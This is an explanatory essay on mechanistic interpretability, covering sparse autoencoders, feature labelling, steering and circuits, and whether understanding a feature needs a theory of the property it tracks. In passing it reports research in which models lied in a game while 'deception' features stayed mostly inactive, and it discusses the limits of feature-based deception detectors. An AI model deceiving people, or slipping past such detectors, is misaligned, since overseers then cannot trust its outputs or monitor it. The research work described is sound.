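# What It Takes to Understand a Feature Inside an AI System

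## What features are and what there is to understand about them

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a pattern inside a trained model that responds to some property of the model's input, such as a topic, a language or a mistake in a piece of code. Researchers look for features because nobody writes down how a language model arrives at its answers. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what those weights compute. Researchers in this field have extracted millions of features and given many of them short names, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" and "deception". Such names can lead people to claim that the model's developers understand the features. Whether they do depends on what a feature is and which of several things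 about it they are supposed to understand.

### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This list is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of a separate unit called a neuron. Researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try the network on any input, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*.

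A single neuron rarely responds to only one kind of input. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and knowing that one is active tells you very little about the input.

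One hypothesised cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the small overlaps between them cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

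Training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain and correct on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower average penalty of ln 2, about 0.69.

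### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector for one token, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a vector of length one that gives the direction of feature i. Each fᵢ is a non-negative number that gives the strength of feature i on this token. After training, the directions stay fixed and only the strengths change from token to token. To get fᵢ, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction together with a penalty proportional to the sum of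 the strengths.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Suppose b is zero, x is (3, 4), and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first plus four times the second gives x exactly, and so does five times the third. The strengths add up to 7 for the first description and 5 for the second, so training favours the second, which has only one active feature. The example also shows why single neurons can be misleading. The first neuron's value is 3 under both descriptions, so we can't tell from it alone whether the first feature or the third is active.

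Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons down into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues add that two autoencoders with different random starting points can recover substantially different features from the same data. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. For now, then, a claim to understand a feature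 is a claim about one term in an approximate description of the model.

### How a feature gets its label

The autoencoder numbers the directions it finds but does not name them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 in its dictionary. To find out what a direction responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. A person or another language model then reads the passages and writes a description. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which a language model reads ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, then writes a label for what distinguishes the first ten, such as "mentions of dogs".

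To check the labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly a thousand activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). The labels fitted strong activations well but weak ones less well. For example, the bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team chose these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the average label fits.

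Such ratings measure specificity, which is whether the property is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is the converse, whether the feature is active when the property is present. Bricken and colleagues could measure both for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because a computer can recognise Arabic characters by their codes. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Yet the feature missed several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a second Arabic feature fired instead. Most properties have no such mechanical test. Templeton and colleagues report that sensitivity was harder to measure. For the bridge feature, they did only a basic check, finding that it fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

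Their work on another feature better shows what a careful label requires. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether it detected only Python typos, they tried the same misspelling in two other programming languages, and it fired there too. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out typos in general. It also fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, in code with no misspellings. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but added that they had not shown it to cover all of them. Few labels are tested this thoroughly. Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made set of 61,521 descriptions and, to guard against bad ones, relabelled the 200 features that mattered most to some of their comparisons.

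### Steering and circuits

Passages that activate a feature show what it responds to. To find out how the feature affects the model's output, researchers steer the model by holding the feature's activation artificially high or low while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned up the code-error feature, the model responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they turned it far down, the model predicted a faulty program's output as if the fault were not there. These results are partly independent evidence for the features' labels, because the labels came from texts that activated the features, while some of the steering was done on texts where they were inactive.

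A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that together carry out a computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's computational graph, with the components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for addition. In a program, it activates on the name of a function that adds numbers, even one that does so only by calling another function. When the model works out the result of such a program, this feature is among the ten that contribute most. When the researchers forced it on for a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. Describing the circuit would mean identifying which earlier features switch the addition feature on and which later ones use it.

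### The vehicle, the property and the role

The word "feature" causes confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two influential interpretability papers. In one of them, features are mostly things inside the network, connected by weights, but occasionally they are properties of the input, such as dogs' heads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, resolve this ambiguity by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content, as philosophers do for brains and maps. The vehicle is the internal item that represents something, here usually a direction in activation space. The content is the property of the input or the world that the vehicle tracks. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content.

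Researchers can ask what a feature represents separately from how the network represents it. For an image model, the first question might be whether it represents dogs or merely fluffy things, and the second whether it does so with a single neuron or with a direction across many. That neuron or direction is called the vehicle, and a third question is its role, meaning how the rest of the computation uses it.

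A developer might understand a feature's vehicle, property or role without understanding the other two. An engineer can have the exact coordinates of the Arabic-script direction, and a record of every token that activated it, without being able to read Arabic. A scholar of Arabic knows the property but has never heard of the vehicle. The role needs separate evidence, because an autoencoder works only from activations, and what it finds could reflect a regularity in the training text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by setting the Arabic feature to zero, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same doubt about a feature that reliably activates whenever a model deceives, since the feature might help cause the deception or might be only a side product of it.

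### Whose understanding

It also matters who needs to understand a feature. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) lists five groups with different needs: developers, who build, train, test and deploy models; theorists, who want to know how models work; ethicists; decision makers who use a model's output; and the people affected by its use. (In that paper, a "feature" is a column of input data rather than a pattern inside the model.) For claims about understanding a model's internals, "developers" can cover both developers and theorists, because the interpretability researchers who examine a model often work for the company that trains it.

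Different people need to understand different things about a system. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who received a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible child abuse, from a model with over 400 inputs. Most of the confusion came from the inputs themselves, which had wordings such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" that a programmer looking for a bug could work with. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines an interpretable system as one that the relevant stakeholders can understand, and gives most weight to the people affected by its decisions. They need to understand enough to contest a decision or do better next time, while a developer has to repair the system and predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

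Building an AI system does not give its developers this understanding. As Fleisher points out, they know how every unit works and how training set the weights, but not why the system does what it does. He argues that some opacity would remain even if they learned which properties a model tracks and which parts track them, because those properties are likely to be complicated and look arbitrary to people.

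Suppose a developer opens a feature browser and finds a feature labeled "deception". Templeton and colleagues found features of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while models lied in a game. The developer knows the English word, but she may not know whether the feature would activate on a bluff at poker, an honest mistake or a true answer that the model has worded to mislead, or whether anything in the model depends on the feature. What has she understood by reading the label? Does she need a theory of deception, a connected account of what it is, what causes it and what follows from it, before she can say she understands the feature?

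## Whether understanding a feature requires a theory of its property

Call the claim that she does need one the theory requirement. It holds that a person understands a feature only if she grasps a coherent, inferentially rich theory of the property that the feature tracks. For a developer, this comes to four conditions:

1. She knows which property the feature tracks.
2. She has a theory of that property.
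3. The theory is coherent, so that its claims are consistent and support one another, and inferentially rich, so that it yields many non-trivial conclusions, including some about cases she has not seen.
4. She can use the theory to draw conclusions about the feature, such as what will activate it, what will not, and how the model's output should change when someone steers it.

This is a reconstruction that joins demands different writers make separately, and most of the philosophers who supply the arguments were writing about people and words, before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. The closest statement comes from physics. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, hold that explanations work only within a theoretical framework that the recipient can follow. Other definitions require less. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025),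 in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpreting a system as explaining what it does in terms a human can understand, which leaves open how much theory the human needs. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model semantically opaque to a user if its decisions rest on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. A model that relies on a feature labeled "deception" would seem not to be opaque in this way, as far as that feature is concerned, to anyone who can read the label. The dispute is therefore over whether a developer who knows the property also needs a theory of it.

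Even a developer who meets all four conditions may not know what the model is doing. Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It could also be representing an outcome as a goal or as something that has happened. Even if a theory of the property is necessary for understanding a feature, it would not be enough for understanding the model.

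### What a complete description leaves out

Developers can inspect every number in a network, but this gives them surprisingly little understanding of how it works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People who teach the subject understand those lines and can compute any aspect of the trained network's representations, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they grasped how the trained network worked. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, but that in general no one can translate the mathematics into intelligible statements about the thing it models. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) also examines what this opacity consists in.

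Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the same gap with a story in *Making AI Intelligible*. A bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. It explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors, and it lets her watch her own data pass through. She points to a neuron in the middle, sees that the first number in its output is 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank at first replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself.

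Suppose we extend the story so that the bank has a sparse autoencoder and can tell Lucie that a certain direction in that layer tracks financial instability. If she knows that irregular income and frequent overdrafts go with financial instability, she can guess which parts of her record raised the number, and check. If she doesn't know what financial instability involves, the phrase is no more useful to her than the number was.

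Scientists who make features by hand usually start with a theory of the property. An economist who feeds a model the ratio of debt to income, for example, has a reason for choosing that ratio. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) contrasts features that scientists derive from raw data themselves with features that a network constructs, and notes that it is hard to tell whether the network's features reflect any considerations from the discipline. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find the pattern first and have to supply the theory afterwards.

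### The parrot and the label

In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the philosopher Robert Brandom compares a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red with a person who says the same words on the same occasions. They may be equally reliable, but only the person understands what she is saying. According to Brandom, this is because she connects her report to other claims. She concludes from "that's red" that the thing is coloured and not green, and she accepts "that's scarlet" as a reason for saying it. The parrot doesn't draw conclusions from its squawk or treat anything as a reason for it.

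Brandom describes chicken-sexers, workers who reliably sort newly hatched chicks into males and females without knowing how they can tell. Like the parrot, they can't defend a verdict by pointing to what they noticed. But they understand their own reports because they know what follows from a chick's being male, for example that it will never lay eggs. By the same reasoning, a developer might understand the property that a feature tracks without knowing the circuit the model uses to detect it.

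A developer can know the correct label for a feature and still understand it no better than a parrot repeating the label. Suppose a feature, number 2,041, is correctly labeled "ergative case marking". Some languages, such as Basque, mark the subject of a verb that has an object, as in "the man ate the bread", differently from the subject of a verb that has none, as in "the man came". The ergative is the marking on the first kind of subject. The developer has never studied linguistics and knows none of this.

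She begins by learning that feature 2,041 is labeled "ergative case marking". Whenever her screen shows that the feature is active, she can then report that the text contains ergative case marking, and her reports will be as accurate as the feature. But the feature does all the detecting, and she adds only the name, which she could do without knowing what ergative case marking is.

Then a colleague asks whether the feature will activate on the Basque for "the man came". Anyone who knows the grammar can work out from the label that it should not, but the developer can't. She also doesn't know what would count as a mistake, so if the feature fired on the wrong noun, she would report ergative case there as confidently as before. Finally, the colleague asks what will happen if they turn the feature up while the model is writing Basque. A linguist would expect ergative endings on nouns that should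 not have them, and would have a reason to doubt the label if none appeared. The developer doesn't know what to expect, so no result would give her a reason to doubt it.

The gap is harder to see with "deception" because the developer speaks English. She already believes that deceivers mean to mislead, so she will expect the feature to stay inactive on honest mistakes. She is ahead of the parrot because of what she knew before she saw the label. But she has not checked that her everyday beliefs about deception fit this feature, and the familiar word makes it easy to forget to check. Wetzel and colleagues caution that people can feel they understand something without understanding it.

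The parrot example supports only part of the theory requirement. The inferences that separate the person from the parrot are everyday ones, and nobody needs a theory of colour to know that red things are not green. Brandom does hold that a person can't have one concept without having many, since each gets its content from its links to others. So by his argument, the developer would need to make many connected inferences about deception, but she would not need to explain why deception happens.

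### What holds a set of examples together

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that explanations are part of ordinary concepts. They opposed the view that a category holds together because its members resemble one another. Any two things, they argued, are alike in countless ways. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than ten tonnes and both take up space. People need some idea of why certain properties go together before they can tell which similarities matter. In another of their examples, a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, and the others conclude that he is drunk. Few people would list jumping into pools among the signs of drunkenness, but they make the connection because they have an idea of what alcohol does to judgement.

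The twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly share countless properties, just as a plum and a lawnmower do, and whoever labels the feature has to pick one. The mistakes that activated the code-error feature, such as a misspelt variable name and a division by zero, look different but belong together because each makes a program go wrong. Only someone who knows how programs run can see that. That person can also think of further cases to try, such as reading past the end of a list.

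Wetzel and colleagues report that researchers in physics usually find it easy to check whether a network has learned a concept they already have in mind, but very difficult to find a new one without any initial ideas. This fits the suggestion that people use a theory to recognise what a feature's examples have in common.

Murphy and Medin's argument is weaker as support for the full requirement. They were describing how people form categories, which doesn't settle what understanding requires. They also used "theory" loosely, to mean any explanation people have in their heads rather than a complete scientific account. A labeller who knows that certain mistakes crash programs has a theory in this sense, even if she can't explain how a compiler finds them.

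### Concepts with little theory behind them

The developer who knows nothing about ergative case could ask a linguist. Hilary Putnam based an argument on this kind of reliance on experts in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of both trees was the same. Yet when he said "elm", he meant elms and not beeches. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some members of a community can tell the trees apart and the rest rely on them. Most of us rely on experts in the same way for words such as "gold" and "aluminium".

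Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that he has it in his wrists and fingers. One day he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. On Burge's reading, the patient had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other ailment that he called by the same name. If Burge is right, a person can have a concept while being wrong about one of the most basic facts about the property.

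On this view, the developer has the concept of ergative case as soon as she adopts the linguists' term and lets them correct her use of it. Companies that build language models could hardly manage without deferring to experts in this way, because a dictionary with millions of features covers more subjects than any team could have theories about.

Cappelen and Dever apply this tradition to AI systems. They hold that the content of a system's states should be explained externalistically, that is, partly by facts outside the system. Their starting thought about Lucie's bank is that the network's outputs concern credit risk because of the network's causal history. If they are right, a developer may be unable to identify the tracked property from the vehicle alone, and may have to look at the data that shaped it. Their account explains what the network's states are about, but it doesn't explain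 what a developer has to know about credit risk once she has found that the states are about it.

Jerry Fodor went further than Putnam and Burge. In *Concepts* (1998) he argued for atomism, the view that most of the concepts for which we have single words have no internal structure and do not consist in any inferences. To have the concept of a doorknob is to have a mental symbol with a lawlike connection to the property of being a doorknob. Theories may help maintain this connection, as a physicist's theories and instruments connect her thoughts to protons, but for Fodor they are not part of the concept. Atomism avoids a difficulty for Brandom. If all of a person's inferences about doorknobs were part of her concept, two people who disagreed about doorknobs would have different concepts and would be talking past each other. Those who side with Brandom therefore have to explain how people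 with different inferences can share a concept, and Fodor thought they could not.

Fodor's account comes close to describing a feature. The Arabic-script direction has a fairly dependable connection to Arabic script, and that connection doesn't require a theory of Arabic. Atomism may be a good account of how a feature comes to stand for its property, but the developer wants to know what the feature will do next.

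Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), denies that understanding a word requires accepting any particular sentence or inference. He describes two fluent speakers who reject "Every vixen is a vixen", about as trivial a sentence as one could find. One thinks the sentence could be true only if there were vixens, and believes, on bad evidence, that foxes do not exist. The other has an unusual theory of vague words, on which borderline cases of "vixen" stop the sentence from being true. Williamson thinks that both speakers understand the sentence and are wrong about it. They use its words as other people do in almost every other case, and their mistakes come from bad theorising rather than ignorance of English. If he is right, it is hard to see which claim about deception a person would have to accept in order to understand the word "deception".

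### Recognition and the regress

Some concepts seem to need no inferences. In *Phenomenal States* (1990), Brian Loar imagines someone who comes across an unfamiliar succulent in the California desert and gets good at spotting others of the same kind. She has no name for the plant and knows nothing of its biology, but she can still think about that kind of plant.

After reading hundreds of passages that activate a feature, a developer may be able to predict whether it will fire on the next one without being able to say why. This skill could matter a great deal for features that match no concept people have a word for. She knows something that a person who has only read the label does not. But she has only learned to imitate the feature. She can't tell whether her skill will carry over to kinds of text she hasn't practised on, and she can't use it to predict what steering will do.

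The regress objection is that a theory of one property relies on other properties, which would need theories too. Suppose the developer's theory is that deceiving people means causing them, on purpose, to believe something false. To use it, she has to understand purpose, belief and falsehood. If understanding a property always takes a theory of it, she needs a theory of belief, which will probably mention evidence and action, and then she needs theories of those. If the series never ends, nobody understands anything. It might instead go in a circle, explaining belief partly by the possibility of being deceived. If it stops at properties she understands without a theory, then understanding a property doesn't always require one.

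A defender could accept the circle. Scientific theories sometimes introduce several quantities together, as Newtonian mechanics does with force and mass, and students come to understand them together. But the developer could then no longer claim to understand one feature at a time, because understanding "deception" would require understanding everything in the circle.

It seems better to let the series of theories stop. A developer can use her theory of deception to predict a feature's behaviour without a theory of what beliefs are, as long as she can usually tell what the people in a text believe. Similarly, a detective needs to know what the suspect believed about the will, but nobody expects him to have a theory of belief.

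### Having a concept and understanding a property

Defenders of the theory requirement can reply to Putnam, Burge, Fodor and Williamson that all four were asking what it takes to have a concept or understand a word, and that understanding a property takes more.

The reply works well against Putnam and Burge. Putnam could talk about elms, but he couldn't have identified which trees in a park were at risk from Dutch elm disease. Burge himself says that his patient has an incomplete understanding. Suppose a feature tracks arthritis, and a medical note describes an inflamed thigh muscle without using the word "arthritis". The patient would expect the feature to fire on the note, and the doctor would not. Although they share the concept, only the doctor's understanding helps predict when the feature fires.

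Fodor's account of having a concept leaves room for a separate account of understanding a property, so the theory requirement survives his objection. But a defender who replies this way sets aside the question Brandom's argument addressed, which was what gives a claim its content. She can still use his parrot as an illustration, but her case then has to rest on what a theory lets a developer do, which is to form expectations about texts nobody has tried and notice when the feature goes wrong.

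Williamson's speakers have theories of their own, so the reply answers their case less easily. Experts on a property also reject one another's theories. Biologists speak of deception in harmless snakes with the colouring of venomous ones, while some philosophers count only intentional acts as deception, and it would be strange to conclude that one of these groups does not understand deception. So the requirement should not be that every developer accept one particular theory. It can still be that each developer have some theory that is good enough for predicting the feature.

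An opponent can turn the reply around. If having the concept of deception differs from understanding deception, then understanding a *feature* that tracks deception may differ from understanding deception too. Wetzel and colleagues separate interpreting an algorithm from understanding the phenomenon that it models, and they note that the first does not necessarily lead to the second. Perhaps developers need only the first. Somebody who installs smoke alarms knows that steam from a shower can set them off as well as fires, and he can know this without a theory of combustion. (Some would go further and say that a developer who gets the results she wants needs no other kind of understanding.)

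The comparison with the smoke alarm installer holds up for features whose behaviour a developer can chart by trying every kind of input that matters. With "deception", however, she cares most about inputs that nobody has thought of. The installer can also predict new cases if he knows that his alarms respond to small particles in the air. He can work out that dust from sanding a floor may set one off, even if he has never seen it happen. He is using a small theory of airborne particles, not of fire, which the alarm is meant to detect. Likewise, the useful theory for a feature is about the property it actually tracks, which may not be the one its label names.

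A good theory of a property can do harm when the feature tracks something else. Sullivan (2022) argues that when a neural network gives scientists little understanding of a phenomenon, the main cause is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon. She gives less weight to the network's complexity or to its being a black box. Her subject is what scientists can learn about the world from a model, but her point also applies to features. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" really tracks talk of secrets. A developer with an excellent theory of deception will draw many false conclusions from the label that a colleague with no theory would not.

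### A weak and a strong version

The theory requirement has a weak version and a strong one, and the objections affect them differently.

On the weak version, a developer understands a feature only if she knows which property it tracks and can use what she knows about the property to draw some correct, non-trivial conclusions about the feature. She doesn't have to make any particular inference, she may get help from experts, and she needs no theory of the other properties that come up in her reasoning. On the strong version, she must herself grasp a theory that explains what brings the property about, and be able to work out from it, without help, how the feature will behave across a wide range of cases.

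The weak version withstands nearly all the objections. It already allows the deference that Putnam and Burge described, and Putnam himself thought that competent speakers must know a few standard facts about a kind, such as that tigers have stripes. Williamson's argument does not apply to it, because he argues against the idea that there are inferences everyone must accept, and the weak version contains no such inferences. Fodor's objection does not apply either, because he was describing how people have concepts, which is a separate question. The regress stops when the developer reaches properties she can handle well enough without a theory.

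However, if the developer passes each question about feature 2,041 to a linguist and repeats the answer, she doesn't understand the feature herself. The linguist understands the grammar but may never have heard of activations. One could say that they understand the feature as a team. For the developer to understand it on her own, the linguist has to explain enough for her to work out the next case without help. For a question like the one about "the man came", that might take ten minutes.

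Recognition without inference is the one objection that the weak version has to answer directly. The weak version implies that a developer who can only predict a feature's activations by feel does not understand the feature. This seems right, because all she can do is measure the feature, and a second copy of the feature would measure it better.

The strong version withstands the objections from Putnam, Burge and Fodor because having a concept is different from understanding a property. It also withstands Williamson's objection if developers can hold rival theories. It would make true claims to understand a feature rare, since few developers have explanatory theories of grammar, medicine and fraud. This does not refute it, because true claims may well be rarer than people suppose.

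The regress is a more serious objection. A theory of deception relies on the concept of belief, so a defender of the strong version has to say why deception needs an explanatory theory and belief does not. The defender could answer that only the property of the feature being studied needs a theory. A developer studying a feature for deception could then treat belief as background, but would need a theory of belief to study a feature for belief. This answer is consistent, but the defender then has to accept that the developer's understanding of any feature rests on properties the developer does not understand by the same standard.

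Simple features are the biggest problem for the strong version. There is hardly any explanatory theory of being an Arabic character, and a developer who knows the character codes and has seen where the Arabic-script feature misses them knows most of what there is to know about how the property bears on the feature. The strong version implies that she does not understand the feature. It also implies that the simpler a property is, the harder it is to understand a feature that tracks it. A defender could let the amount of theory required vary with the property, requiring a great deal for deception and almost none for a script, but for the script this is just the weak version. The strong version is at best true only of features whose properties have causes and consequences that a developer needs to know about to predict what the feature will do in untested cases.

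## Criteria for grasping a theory of a property

To apply either version of the requirement, someone has to judge whether a developer's beliefs about a property amount to a theory and whether she can use it. Philosophers who have proposed tests for this took most of their examples from physics and chemistry, where the right answers are usually clear.

### Coherence

Jonathan Kvanvig argues in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that people understand a subject when they grasp how the pieces of a large body of information explain and support one another. A person could know every piece separately and still not understand the subject.

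Suppose someone believes five things about acids: they taste sour, turn blue litmus paper red, fizz on chalk, conduct electricity when dissolved in water, and are cancelled out by alkalis. These beliefs are consistent, but none of them gives her a reason to believe another, so if she forgot one, she couldn't work it out from the other four. Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), treats consistency as only the minimum for coherence. On his account, a set of beliefs becomes more coherent as its members support one another more, and less coherent as it splits into unconnected groups or leaves more anomalies unexplained.

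Someone checking a theory can turn this into three tests. To test consistency, she looks for two claims that imply opposite conclusions about the same case. To test mutual support, she sets one claim aside and asks whether the rest would make it likely. To test exceptions, she collects cases that go against the theory and asks whether the theory explains them, which matters more than how many there are. For example, penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. A person who knows how wing size and body weight affect flight can explain penguins, and can guess that the great auk, a heavy seabird with tiny wings, couldn't fly either. Merely adding "except penguins" to the rule gives no basis for that guess.

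Beliefs are easy to keep coherent when there are few of them. Someone whose only belief about acids is that they turn litmus red won't contradict herself about acids, and she has no exceptions to explain until she finds an acid that doesn't turn it red.

### Inferential richness

A rich theory yields many conclusions, but counting them takes care because any claim has endless trivial consequences. If acids turn litmus red, they turn this strip red and that strip red, and they turn litmus either red or green. A workable rule is to count two conclusions separately only if learning that one is true would give a person without the theory no more reason to expect the other. For example, learning that a liquid reddens litmus gives a person who knows no chemistry no reason to expect that it will fizz on chalk, so the two count separately for a theory that implies both.

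Someone who grasps a theory of a property should also be able to reason in both directions, from the property to its effects and from evidence to the property. A medical student may be able to recite the symptoms of measles yet fail to recognise it in a child with a fever and white spots inside the cheeks. A developer needs to reason from evidence to the property when she decides whether a passage contains deception, and from the property to its effects when she predicts what steering will do.

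Finally, the person should be able to draw conclusions about cases they have not met, including cases that never happened. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats understanding as an ability that people show by making correct inferences, many of them about what would have happened if things had been different. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, trace a similar idea to the philosopher James Woodward, for whom "seeing" how things connect means being able to answer such what-if questions.

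Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of a test. The other computes d = ½gt², where g is gravitational acceleration and t is time. This formula ignores air resistance, so the second system is right on only 76% of the same test. Equating understanding with test scores implies that the first system understands falling better.

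But a table with entries for one second and two seconds doesn't give the distance for one and a half seconds, which the formula puts at about 11 metres. It also doesn't give how far the object would fall in two seconds on the Moon, where g is about a sixth of its value on Earth. The formula gives about 3 metres. A developer who has recorded every passage that activated a feature has something like the table, however long her record is.

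The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed measuring understanding by compression. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) describes his account as saying that people understand something better the more information about it they can generate from what they have memorised. This corrects for the sheer number of facts a person knows, since someone who repeats a thousand memorised facts about acids has generated nothing. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses a similar scale for neural networks, from those that only memorise their training data to those with a compact internal model that predicts well across many conditions.

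### Using the theory

A person can have a coherent, rich theory without grasping it, much as she can own a book she hasn't read. "Grasp" is the usual word, but Grimm (2005) complains in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* that philosophers who use it generally don't explain what grasping involves. Several more recent accounts explain it in terms of what a person can do.

Alison Hills gives a particularly explicit list in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose the limescale in a kettle disappeared because somebody boiled vinegar in it, and the acid in vinegar dissolves limescale. For Hills, a person who understands why the limescale disappeared believes this explanation and, in the right circumstances, can do six things:

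1. follow the explanation when someone else gives it;
2. give it in her own words;
3. conclude that the limescale will disappear, when told that there is hot vinegar in the kettle;
4. draw a matching conclusion about a similar case, such as that lemon juice will leave dull marks on a marble worktop (marble and limescale are mostly the same mineral);
5. give the right explanation when told only that the limescale has disappeared;
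6. give the right explanation in a similar case, such as suggesting spilt lemon juice when told about dull marks on marble.

The similar cases expose rote learning best. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) describes a biology student who has to work out how fast gene variants die out in a population. The standard models assume that animals mate at random. When animals mate with their neighbours instead, biologists correct for this by replacing the true population size in the model with a smaller number, called the effective population. The student has memorised formulas for this number and the conditions for using each, and he gets every straightforward exercise right. But he doesn't know why the model needs a number other than the real one, so he doesn't know what to do when a case fits none of his formulas. Strevens adds that memorising the definition of effective population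 would not help the student unless he could use it.

Henk de Regt's criterion applies to whole theories. According to Lawrence and colleagues, he holds that scientists understand a theory if they can reason about its consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Take the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules that press on a container's walls by hitting them. Someone who understands it can see, without an equation, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

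A mistake that chemistry students make shows why the criterion is useful. The pH scale measures the concentration of hydrogen ions in a solution. Pure water has a pH of 7, acids have a lower pH, and each step up the scale means a tenfold drop in concentration. A student takes hydrochloric acid with a pH of 3 and dilutes it a million times with pure water. A million is six tenfold steps, so he adds 6 to 3 and reports a pH of 9, which is alkaline. A student who meets De Regt's criterion sees at once that adding water to an acid can't produce an alkali, and looks for the error. (Water supplies a few hydrogen ions of its own, so the pH levels off just below 7.)

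Before his work on compression, Wilkenfeld proposed in *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013) that a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she can alter in small ways to draw useful conclusions or act effectively. For example, when a bridge is closed, someone with a map in her head can plan another route, while someone who has only memorised a correct list of turns cannot.

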